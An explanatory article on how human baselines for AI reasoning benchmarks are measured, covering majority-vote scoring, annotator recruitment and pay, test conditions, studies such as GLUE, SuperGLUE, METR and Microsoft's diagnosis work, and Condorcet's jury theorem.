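# Human baselines for AI reasoning benchmarks: majority votes, solve times and the human ceiling

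## What is a human baseline, and how does it differ from a human ceiling?

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets, under stated conditions, on a test that researchers also give to AI models. Claims that a model has reached or passed human level at a kind of task rely on this score. For most baselines, a few people answer a sample of the questions, and researchers combine their answers into one number. The human ceiling is the best score people could reach under stated conditions of skill, time, tools and teamwork. Readers tend to mistake the baseline for the ceiling.

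### Benchmarks and answer keys

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric (a rule that turns a system's outputs into one score) that a research community takes to represent some task or ability and uses to compare methods. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a physical mark used as the reference point for elevations (*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). A reasoning benchmark is one whose questions require the test-taker to work something out, though many well-known benchmarks mix reasoning with plain recall.

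*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a collection of language-understanding tasks, includes a question that presents the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks for the cause. The options are that the sun was rising and that the grass was cut. The answer key, which lists the answers the benchmark counts as correct, has the rising sun. Accuracy is the share of questions on which a test-taker's answer matches the key. Because people write answer keys and make mistakes in them, accuracy strictly measures agreement with the key, which is usually but not always the same as being right.

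### Why a model's score needs a human score

In 2020 the language model GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. This is clearly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but the score alone doesn't show whether GPT-3 did poorly on an easy test or remarkably well on one that most people would fail.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the MMLU test, gives two human figures. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who do small paid tasks online, scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. They based the expert estimate on 95th-percentile scores from the real exams behind the questions, such as roughly 87% on the US Medical Licensing Examination, and made an educated guess where they had no such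 data. They did not give the test to a panel of experts. GPT-3 scored nine points above the crowdworkers but less than half the expert estimate, so whether it had reached "human level" on MMLU depends on which figure is the baseline.

A second use of human scores is to show how much room for improvement a benchmark has left. The best-known early study, *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), measured human performance for this purpose on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Human scores also change less over time than the top model score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, gives this stability as one reason to prefer comparisons with humans to comparisons with other recent models.

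### How a human study runs

A human baseline study has four steps, and SuperGLUE's is a fair example. First, the researchers choose annotators, the people whose answers to the benchmark questions are used to measure human performance. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) describes how the SuperGLUE team did this for six of the ten tasks. The team hired crowdworkers through Mechanical Turk, had them practise on example questions, and kept those who did at least as well as the median worker.

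The next step is to choose a subset of the benchmark's questions for people to answer. Models can answer all of them, but people are slow and cost money. MMLU's test set has 14,079 questions, which would take one annotator about 235 hours at a minute each. SuperGLUE drew 100 questions at random from each task. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, this was 3% of the test set.

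Five crowdworkers labelled each sampled SuperGLUE question. To score the answers against the key, researchers have to decide how to combine five people's answers into one number. The SuperGLUE team used a majority vote, taking the most common answer as the human answer. The general design is still in use. *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark about social understanding in videos, for example, has a baseline from five annotators and 300 randomly sampled questions.

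Scoring is harder when the answers are free text. In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the answer to each question is a stretch of words from a Wikipedia passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected at least three crowdworkers' answers to every test question, treated one as the human's attempt and used the others as the key. People scored 77.0% when the words had to match exactly and 86.8% on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Most of the misses were differences in phrasing, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", so much of the gap between 77.0% and 100% has little to do with how well people read.

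### Four human scores from the same answers

Suppose three annotators, A, B and C, answer the same ten questions. A tick marks an answer that matches the key. The "majority" column shows whether at least two of the three were right.

| Questions | A | B | C | Majority right | Anyone right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | yes | yes |
| 4, 5 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | yes | yes |
| 6 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | yes | yes |
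| 7, 8 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | yes | yes |
| 9 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | no | yes |
| 10 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | no | no |
| **Total** | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Together, the annotators gave 20 correct answers out of 30, so their average individual accuracy is 66.7%. The best individual score is 70%. The majority-vote accuracy, the share of questions on which the most common answer matches the key, is 80%. The solved-by-anyone rate, the share of questions that at least one annotator answered correctly, is 90%.

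Suppose a model averages 75% over repeated runs on these ten questions. It scores above both the average annotator and the best one, but below the majority vote and even further below the share of questions that at least one annotator solved. All four comparisons are correct, but a writer who reports only one can make the model look superhuman or well short of human.

The choice of baseline affects any figure calculated from it. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) expresses the best model's score on each benchmark as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means the model scored 5% above the baseline. On that scale, the model in the example would score 112% if the baseline were average individual accuracy and 83% if it were the share of problems that at least one person solved.

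Some leaderboards (public rankings of models by score) mix these scoring rules. SuperGLUE's overall human score of 89.8 is an average over tasks. On the task of deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the human score of 80.0% is the mean of individual annotators' scores, as Tedeschi and colleagues point out. On the task of deciding whether one text implies another, the human score of 93.6% is based on a majority vote of five annotators. The scoring rules and the tasks may both contribute to the difference, but the published scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

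The method for calculating human accuracy on SQuAD changed between versions. For SQuAD 2.0, which added questions that the passage does not answer, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) took a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. They wrote in *Know What You Don't Know* that the earlier single-person method had probably underestimated human accuracy. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that evaluators state which summary statistic they used for people and why, and say so if people answered only a subset of the questions.

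### Why one number cannot serve as both baseline and ceiling

A human baseline is a record of how a particular group of people performed, while a human ceiling is a claim about how well people could perform, including people who weren't tested. Low pay, vague instructions or fatigue can lower a baseline without changing the ceiling. On MMLU, unspecialized crowdworkers scored 34.5%. That is a good baseline for that group, but as an estimate of the ceiling it would be at least fifty points too low if the expert estimate is roughly right.

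A human baseline sets a lower bound on the human ceiling. If a group scored 80% without relying on lucky guesses, then people can score at least 80% under those conditions. Nangia and Bowman made this explicit by calling their GLUE figure a "conservative estimate".

None of the four numbers in the table measures the human ceiling either. The solved-by-anyone rate is 90%, but no annotator scored that high, and a team could reach it only by knowing to trust C over A and B on question 9. The ceiling could also be above 90%, since a fourth annotator might solve question 10. Adding annotators can raise the best individual score and the solved-by-anyone rate but never lower them, so both depend on how many people the researchers hired.

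In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose placing an AI system within the distribution of scores from a large, representative sample of educated adults. They advise further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system at the 99th percentile on every ability, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human capabilities. They note that requiring the system to match the highest score in the sample would be a somewhat stronger test, but that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

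Some current work also confuses a baseline with a ceiling. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) is about predicting the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users to see which does better. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience predicted the outcomes of 50 past tests and were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 24 of the 50. The paper concludes that "the practical human ceiling on this task is chance". The result is an informative baseline, and it agrees with an older survey in which more than 200 practitioners also did no better than chance on average. But it does not establish a ceiling, because an average at chance is compatible with a few people being good at the task, and the study does not settle how practitioners would do with more time, with records of similar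 past tests, or in discussion with one another.

A ceiling is also a poor guide to whether a model could do as well as the person who ordinarily does the job, because a model below the ceiling may still outscore nearly everybody. When IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov at chess, and its Watson system played the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, everyone knew the comparison was with the best available people. Tedeschi and colleagues complain that language researchers have instead estimated a vague "human baseline" and treated it as an established level that systems simply need to beat.

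### The leaderboards of 2016 to 2019

Human baselines took their present form on language leaderboards such as SQuAD's. When SQuAD came out in 2016, the human F1 score was 86.8%, compared with 51.0% for the researchers' own model. The human score was meant to show that the questions were answerable and that models had much room to improve, and an error of a few points hardly mattered for that purpose.

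Models quickly passed the human scores on several language benchmarks. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), they passed the human F1 score of 91.2% on a revised version of SQuAD in September 2018, and the human score on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019, ten months after that benchmark's first entry. By July 2019 the best model on GLUE scored 88.4, compared with 87.1 for people. Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE as a harder replacement, on which people scored 89.8 and their strongest baseline model scored 71.5. In 2023, Tedeschi and colleagues found that the human baseline ranked 8th on SuperGLUE, 23rd on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0. By spring 2026, Stanford HAI reported that models met or exceeded the human baseline on MMLU, and had reached or approached it on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics.

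The details of how a human baseline is measured did not affect the verdict in 2016, when the deficit was 36 points, but they do when the lead is 1.3 points, as on GLUE. In the ten-question example, the choice of scoring rule alone moves the human score by 23 points. The comparison also depends on whether A, B and C were the right people to ask, and whether they had the time and tools that the model had. We also need to know what their majority vote measures, when none of them scored 80% alone, and how far the figures might move with ten other questions or three other people. Perhaps nobody solved question 10 because it is hard, or perhaps the key is wrong. The researchers did not record solve times, from seeing a question to submitting an answer, and it is an open question whether those times would reliably indicate difficulty or predict which questions a model gets right. Two further questions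 are how many annotators it would take to learn something about the ceiling, and how close a model's score has to be to a human score for the two to count as equal.

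## Who should take the test, and under what conditions?

Researchers who measure human performance choose whom to recruit, how much practice and instruction to give them, what to pay them, how much time to allow, which tools to permit and whose answers to discard. All of these choices can change the human score, and most have an equivalent in how models are tested.

| Choice | Likely effect on the human score | Matching condition for a model |
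|---|---|---|
| Recruiting experts instead of general crowdworkers | Raises it where the task needs training | Picking a stronger or specialised model |
| Giving more practice questions, with the answers | Raises it | Worked examples in the prompt, or extra training on the task |
| Writing fuller instructions | Raises it | The same instructions in the prompt |
| Paying more, or adding a bonus for correct answers | Probably raises it | None; the nearest is the effort engineers put into the prompt |
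| Setting a tighter time limit | Lowers it | A cap on the model's reasoning, steps or running cost |
| Allowing search, reference works or software | Raises it | The same tools |
| Allowing second tries or teamwork | Raises it | Several runs per question, or several models conferring |
| Screening out careless workers | Raises it | Dropping a model's failed or malformed runs |

The details can reverse these tendencies. For example, a bonus for speed works against a bonus for accuracy, and a flat fee per question encourages people to rush.

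Screening also changes whom the score describes. The SuperGLUE team set its cut-off at the median, so its human score describes roughly the better half of the people who tried. A qualifying test like this can exclude careful workers who find the task hard along with careless ones. Nangia and Bowman set a much lower bar for GLUE, 65% on the practice questions, and meant it only to encourage a reasonable effort. They couldn't have used a strict one, because workers could look at the correct practice answers and then change their own.

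### Experts, crowdworkers and insiders

CoLA is the GLUE task that asks whether a sentence is grammatical. Its score is a correlation between the test-taker's answers and the answer key, scaled so that perfect agreement gives 100 and guessing gives about 0. Crowdworkers scored 66.4 in the GLUE study, while linguistics PhD students scored 71.3 in an earlier study by CoLA's creators.

Both figures come from the majority vote of five people, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the difference. Nangia and Bowman attribute it to expertise, which is plausible. But the students judged 200 sentences and the crowdworkers 500, so some of the 4.9-point difference may come from which sentences each group saw.

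BigBird, the top model on GLUE in May 2019, scored 65.4 on CoLA, one point behind the crowdworkers and about six behind the linguists. Whether models had nearly caught up with humans therefore depended on which group was the baseline. Linguists are the better group for measuring how much room for improvement CoLA has left, though probably the worse one for finding out how ordinary speakers judge sentences.

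Familiarity with a particular job can matter more than general expertise. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, timed programmers on issues from one of its own code repositories. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain the code. These contractors were of the kind METR hires for its human baselines, skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average.

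That range comes from only four issues in one repository. Maintainers fixed three of them in five minutes each, while contractors took 69, 81 and 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's fix still needed changes before it could be merged, so the ratio for that issue is, if anything, too low. Four issues are too few to show how large the difference usually is, but they leave little doubt that contractors take longer.

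The contractors knew how to program, but they didn't know this codebase or the tools it used, and some had to look up what those tools were. To match a maintainer's conditions, a model would need access to the project's documentation and history, or to whatever else a maintainer remembers.

METR also ran three models from 2024 on the same issues. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times reasonably well and the maintainers' times badly. One issue involved adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in five minutes, a contractor needed over an hour and a half, and none of the three models completed it in about 30 runs. A writer could accurately report this as a failure on a five-minute task or on a ninety-minute task.

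### Practice and instructions

Annotators on GLUE learned each task from short instructions and 20 practice examples, while the model BERT learned from the full training sets, the largest of which held 393,000 examples. This made a visible difference on QQP, which asks whether two questions on Quora mean the same thing. People scored 59.5 and BERT scored 72.1 on F1, which balances missed matches against false ones.

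BERT probably doesn't understand Quora questions that much better than people do, and Nangia and Bowman suspected that their instructions contributed to the gap. They had struggled to write concise guidance that matched the answer key, and they had no access to the guidelines behind the original labels. A person with 20 examples mostly has to guess at the labellers' habits, including unwritten ones, which a model can learn from 364,000 labelled pairs. Part of BERT's lead therefore comes from knowing how the labellers applied the labels.

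Researchers sometimes withhold help from human test-takers on purpose. Annotators for WiC, the SuperGLUE task about whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, got no dictionary definitions, so that they would face the same difficulty as a model that gets no list of senses. The four annotators, none of them lexicographers, scored between 79% and 82%. Lexicographers with a dictionary might well have agreed more often with the answer key, which came from dictionaries.

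### The 2023 review of SuperGLUE and SQuAD

By 2023, models had exceeded the human score on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks and on both versions of SQuAD. Tedeschi and colleagues examined how researchers had obtained those human scores. The table shows their findings.

| Test | Who answered | Hourly pay | Part of the test set answered | How researchers combined the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | 4 annotators | Not given | 300 of 1,400 | Average of individual scores |
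| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 4 native speakers | Not given | All 166 | Majority vote |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | Crowdworkers, 5 per question | $17.00, and $7.60 in training | 500 of 3,000 | Majority vote |
| ReCoRD (reading with common sense) | 2,257 crowdworkers | $3.60 | All 10,000 | Not given |
| The other six SuperGLUE tasks | Crowdworkers, 5 per question | $23.75 | 3% to 40% on five tasks, all of the sixth | Majority vote |
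| SQuAD 1.1 | Crowdworkers, at least 3 per question | $9.00 | All | One answer scored against the others |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowdworkers, 4.8 per question on average | $10.50 | All | Majority vote |

A single column of "human" scores on a leaderboard thus combined results from people who earned $3.60 an hour and people who earned $23.75, and it mixed averages with majority votes. On seven of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only part of the test set while models answered all of it. Using a random sample adds sampling error to the human score, though it doesn't favour either side. For many tasks, the published record also omitted the number of annotators, their background and nationality, or the training and guidelines they received.

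SQuAD 1.1 also told workers to allow two minutes for five questions, or 24 seconds each, while SQuAD 2.0 asked for a minute per question. The slower pace should have helped people, but the questions and the scoring rule changed too, so we can't tell from the two human scores how much it helped.

Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that the $3.60 pay rate may be one reason why people trailed the best models on ReCoRD, scoring 91.7 against 96.4. They also suggest that the unknown rate on MultiRC might explain why people scored only 81.8 there. These are reasonable guesses, but the tasks also differ in difficulty and in who answered them, and none of these studies isolated the effect of pay by offering different rates for the same questions. The same review also found errors in MultiRC's answer key, which are another possible explanation for the low score.

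The review concludes that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance in the language models of the time, but that nobody could claim people were still better without a properly run comparison. The evidence supports this conclusion. The review shows that the human scores were imprecise and gives reasons to think several were too low, but it doesn't establish how much higher they would have been under better conditions.

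To address the faults it found, the paper recommends that benchmark creators train annotators properly and pay them more, roughly as engineers put effort into improving a system. Creators should report who the annotators were, how many answered each question, what instructions they had and how the score was computed. They should also release each person's answers so that others can recompute the human score under a different rule.

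The systems that beat people on SuperGLUE were specialised models with extra training on each task. ChatGPT, which had no such training, was still well behind on the same questions. On COPA, the task with the shadow on the grass, it scored 58.0 when people scored 100. Today's general models are far stronger, and nobody uses SuperGLUE to find out whether they have reached human level. But the review remains useful as a list of what can go wrong, because researchers still build cheap baselines in much the same way.

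### What newer studies do differently

METR took the more expensive approach to its baselines for software tasks. Kwa and colleagues tested professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the longer tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, with the same means of acting on the task, and earned bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than others. They also recorded their screens and audio so that METR could check for cheating, and the researchers dropped attempts in which someone had used a forbidden AI tool.

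This addresses several of the 2023 complaints, because the people are qualified, motivated and observed. But METR's payment scheme still lowered the human success rate, because it sometimes made it worthwhile to give up early and move on to a task that was more likely to pay.

The rules on tools also varied within METR's own set. On seven research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench, people had eight hours each and could use AI assistants. Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores. It did inflate them as a measure of what unaided engineers can do, but banning the assistants would have understated what engineers achieve in an ordinary working day, and would understate it more each year.

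### What reference materials did for physicians

Microsoft has published two versions of a study comparing physicians with an AI system on hard diagnoses, and the rules on tools changed between them.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when the test-taker asks for it. The test-taker can take any number of steps before committing to one diagnosis. A second model then grades that diagnosis against the published answer on a five-point scale written by physicians. A score of four or five counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same as for the published diagnosis.

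Twenty-one physicians from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, took part. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They averaged 19.9% accuracy on the 56 most recent cases, and the best physician reached 41%. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, scored about 80% in one setting and 85.5% in its most accurate one.

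The researchers wanted to measure the physicians' own diagnostic ability, and they gave two reasons for the ban. The original cases are online, so a search might have turned up the answer, and some search engines now show AI-written summaries, so a physician who used one would partly be reporting a model's answer. At the time, The Stack questioned the comparison in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* because the doctors had worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. Nori and colleagues concede much of this and call their physician figures a first-order approximation.

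The physicians had no time limit, but they were also under some time pressure because they were to complete as many cases as they could during the study period. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, though the journal selects its cases for being difficult and instructive.

The newer version appeared in *Science* in October 2026, when Microsoft AI announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This time physicians could consult reference materials. They got 36% of the complex cases right and MAI-DxO got 83%, according to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Yesil's *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026) gives a range of 22% to 36% for the generalists' accuracy.

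The 16-point gap between 19.9% and 36% may not be due to reference materials alone, because the two versions may also differ in their physicians and cases. But even if the references accounted for the whole gap, the AI system would still be 47 points ahead. The Stack's objection was fair, and the 2026 result largely answers the part about reference materials, at least for generalists.

As IT之家 points out, cases like these usually go to specialists or multidisciplinary teams, and those specialists weren't in the comparison. Nori and colleagues had already asked in 2025 whether such a system should be compared with individual physicians or with something like a whole hospital team. The question is especially relevant to their own system, MAI-DxO, in which a single language model plays five doctors, one of whom keeps the list of likely diagnoses while another argues against the leading one.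 The 85.5% figure comes from running several of these panels in parallel and having a further panel choose the final diagnosis. The closest human equivalent would be several groups of doctors conferring over each case, but the 2025 study compared the system with doctors working alone.

The result supports the claim that the AI system does far better on very hard cases than generalists do, with or without reference books. It doesn't establish the human ceiling on these cases, because specialists working together might score far above 36%.

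### Should people and models face identical conditions?

These disputes reflect two views of what makes a comparison fair. One is that people and models should get the same questions, information, tools and number of attempts, because any difference in conditions could cause a difference in scores. The other is that each should work under conditions that show what it can do, even if those conditions differ.

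In the GLUE study, Nangia and Bowman retrained BERT on fewer examples to bring its conditions closer to those of the human annotators, who had seen 20. Its average score fell from 80.5 with the full training sets to 75.8 with at most 5,000 examples per task and 68.5 with at most 500. The human score was 87.1. On the Quora questions, BERT led people by 12.6 points with the full training set but trailed them by 3.7 with only 1,000 examples, so its original lead is not evidence that it understood those questions better than people did.

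Yet 500 examples are still 25 times as many as 20. BERT had also processed a large body of English text before it saw any of them, and the annotators had been speaking and reading for decades. Even if researchers equalise the number of labelled examples, they can't equalise what the model and the people have already learned. The main weakness of demanding identical conditions is that nobody can literally meet the demand, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

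The other view is based on a distinction in linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence when tired hasn't forgotten the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons of people with machines often neglect this distinction and treat a failure caused by the test's constraints as a lack of ability.

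Firestone's main examples come from image recognition. Some images look like meaningless patterns to people, while an image classifier confidently labels them as particular objects. Some of this apparently deep difference in how the two see comes from the form of the answer, because the classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels and people can say that they see nothing. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people such images and asked them to guess which label the machine had chosen, their accuracy was well above chance. In this case the fairer comparison also had more similar conditions, so the two views don't always conflict. Firestone argues that researchers have to ask how each constraint affects each side, and that sometimes the fair solution is a different test for each.

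In 2022, Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, described a case where the unequal treatment had favoured people. Earlier work had found that language models handled nested sentences less reliably than people do. In a nested sentence such as "the dogs that the girl beside the cars feeds are asleep", the reader has to match each verb to the right noun. The people had received instructions and training on the task, and the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, much less material than the human training, they outperformed the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

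One reply is that examples in a prompt may teach the task, in which case the new score measures how quickly a model learns and is a weaker measure of what it could already do. But people may also learn the task as they take the test. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. If so, the original finding compared people who had practised with models that had not.

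A researcher who dislikes a result can always object that the test conditions failed to bring out the real ability, since one could try another prompt on the model or give the annotators another week of training. The best protection is to decide in advance how much help models and annotators will get, and to report it.

The purpose of the comparison also matters. If researchers propose a language model as a theory of how people process grammar, it is informative that the model needs examples and people don't. If they want to know whether the model can do a task, they should give it the examples, since any sensible user would.

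The two Microsoft studies show why the choice between these views matters. In the 2025 study, both the AI system and the physicians could only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis. By the standard of identical conditions, this was a nearly ideal comparison. But the AI system had learned a great deal of medical literature in training, while physicians look up much of what they need, so the ban on looking things up put the physicians at a greater disadvantage. The 2026 rules are better for judging which of the two makes more accurate diagnoses in practice, and testing specialists who could confer with colleagues would be better still.

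## What does a majority vote of three or five people measure?

A majority vote measures a panel's combined judgment, which can be more accurate than that of any member. In the ten-question example, the vote scored 80% although the best annotator scored 70%. How much more accurate the vote is than its members depends largely on whether they get the same questions wrong, so we can't infer how accurate each member was from the voted score alone.

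### From separate answers to one score

Researchers usually give each question to three or five people, who answer independently. They take the most common answer as the panel's answer, using a rule to break ties, and compare it with the answer key. Different people may answer each question, in which case the score describes a pool of workers rather than a fixed team.

An odd number of people can't tie on a two-option question, but five people facing four options can split 2–2–1, and an even-sized panel can tie on any question. Researchers can break a tie at random or give fractional credit, which give the same score on average. Counting every tie as wrong gives a lower score. Researchers can also pick whichever label is more common in the dataset, though this uses information the annotators may not have had.

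A majority vote records only the winning answer, so a 3–2 split counts the same as a 5–0 one. It also discards a lone correct answer, which matters for estimating the human ceiling. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives the example of two comments that both end up labelled "toxic", although raters favoured that label much more clearly for one than for the other.

A narrow majority is weak evidence of what most people would answer. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new answers to each of about 3,100 questions on which only three of five original annotators had agreed. The questions came from two datasets and ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The most common new answer differed from the original majority's on 25% of the questions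 from one dataset and 32% from the other. For a question describing a woman on a bench wearing headphones, three of the original five annotators thought it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither".

If only 7% of people would choose a particular answer, a random group of five will give it a majority about 0.3% of the time, so a dataset of 10,000 questions could contain some majorities that arose by chance. The new annotators also received different instructions and had to pass stricter checks, which may explain some of the changes.

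### The GLUE study of 2019

Many later baselines follow the human study of GLUE. Average model scores on the benchmark had risen from 70.0 at its launch to 83.9 by May 2019, and Nangia and Bowman wanted to know how much room was left for improvement.

The researchers hired workers through Hybrid, a platform similar to Mechanical Turk, and gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples for each of GLUE's nine tasks. They drew 500 random questions from each task's test set, except for WNLI, where they used 145 of the 147 available. Five different workers answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the human answer.

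Two tasks needed special rules. MNLI has three labels, and about 2% of its questions ended in a tie between two of them. The researchers gave these questions whichever of the two labels was more common in the development set, a separate set of questions used to tune models. This rule can't have changed the MNLI score by more than about two points, or the overall score by more than about 0.2. On STS-B, where people rate how similar two sentences are, the researchers averaged the five ratings.

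Because the test answers were private, the researchers sent the panel's answers to GLUE's organisers for scoring. The panel scored 87.1 overall, against 80.5 for BERT.

| Task | What it asks | People (vote of five) | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 66.4 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | 97.8 | 94.9 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences paraphrase each other? | 80.8 | 85.4 |
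| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 92.7 | 87.6 |
| QQP | Do two Quora questions mean the same? | 80.4 | 89.3 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 92.0 | 86.7 |
| QNLI | Does a sentence answer a question? | 91.2 | 92.7 |
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 93.6 | 70.1 |
| WNLI | Does a sentence follow, given what a pronoun refers to? | 95.9 | 65.1 |

Scores are accuracies, except for CoLA and STS-B, which use correlations. When GLUE has two measures for a task, the table gives the first, but the overall score averages both.

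People led on six of the nine tasks, but RTE and WNLI account for about 6.0 points of their 6.6-point overall lead. On the other seven tasks, people were ahead by only 0.6 points on average. RTE and WNLI also had the smallest training sets, with about 2,500 and 634 examples, and BERT's 65.1 on WNLI is no better than always giving the most common answer. The 87.1 therefore shows that a panel of lightly trained workers could do all nine tasks reasonably well, and the comparison with BERT mainly shows how badly BERT did with little training data.

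Wang and colleagues note that by July 2019, models had passed the human estimate on GLUE overall and on four of its tasks. On WNLI, new ways of generating training data raised models' scores to 90.4% within months. Wang and colleagues based their own crowdworker study for SuperGLUE on the GLUE procedure.

### What voting should add, according to Condorcet

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how accurate a majority vote should be. His jury theorem applies to questions with two options, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability $p$, and that the voters are independent, meaning that one person's being right or wrong tells you nothing about whether the next person will be. For an odd number of voters $n$, the probability that the majority is right is

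$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The formula adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the voters are right. With three voters who are each right 80% of the time, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

| Each person's accuracy | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
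| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 65% | 71.8% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Adding voters pushes the majority vote's accuracy towards 100% when individual accuracy is above 50%, and towards zero when it is below 50%, because the panel then picks the wrong answer more often. At exactly 50%, adding voters makes no difference. This fits the A/B-test study, in which the majority vote of fifteen practitioners did no better than their average.

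The formula can't recover the individual annotators' accuracy from the voted score alone. On RTE, which has two options, the GLUE panel's five-worker vote scored 93.6%. If every worker had the same chance of being right on every question and they erred independently, each would have scored about 79% alone. If all five had given identical answers throughout, each would have scored 93.6% alone. BERT's 70.1% is about 9 points below an individual worker under the first assumption and over 23 points below under the second.

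### Questions of mixed difficulty

The formula assumes that a person is equally likely to be right on every question, which is almost never true of a benchmark. Suppose that each person is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 40% of the time on the hard half. Average individual accuracy is then 65%, and the formula predicts 76.5% for a vote of five based on that average.

To get the true figure, we have to apply the formula to each half separately. A majority of five voters is right 99.1% of the time on the easy questions and 31.7% on the hard ones, for an average of 65.4%. Voting therefore adds less than half a percentage point instead of the predicted 11.5.

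Adding voters beyond three lowers the majority vote's score. Three voters would score 66.2%, five 65.4% and seven 64.4%, which is below the average person's score. A very large panel would score close to 50%, because its majority would get nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong. A large panel's vote mainly measures the share of questions on which the correct answer is the most popular one.

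The voters in this example are still independent on any given question. They look correlated only across the whole test, because they all tend to fail on the hard half. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann raise a closely related objection to the theorem itself. They argue that its two premises, independence and competence, are in tension. To make voters independent, we have to hold fixed whatever they have in common, such as the wording of a particular question and its misleading clues. But once we look at one question, we can no longer assume that people are more likely to be right than wrong.

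Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the theorem's best-known result, that huge groups are infallible, is an artefact of premises nobody has justified, but they defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. That claim seems right for many kinds of question, but it isn't safe to assume for a benchmark whose creators deliberately chose questions that people find hard.

### Mistakes that people share

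Keeping annotators apart stops them from copying each other, but they can still make the same mistake because they share a misconception. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people are tempted to say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. If 60% of people give the tempting answer and the rest are right, a majority vote of five people will be wrong 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98% of the time.

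There is a standard way to express how much shared error costs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

Here $\bar{\varphi}$ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. It is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always fail on the same questions. Kohli applied the formula to the 100-answer questions from Nie and colleagues, including a third set with two options per question. Panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set. At the same correlation, a panel of five would be equivalent to about 3.0 to 3.8 independent votes, and a panel of three to about 2.3 to 2.6.

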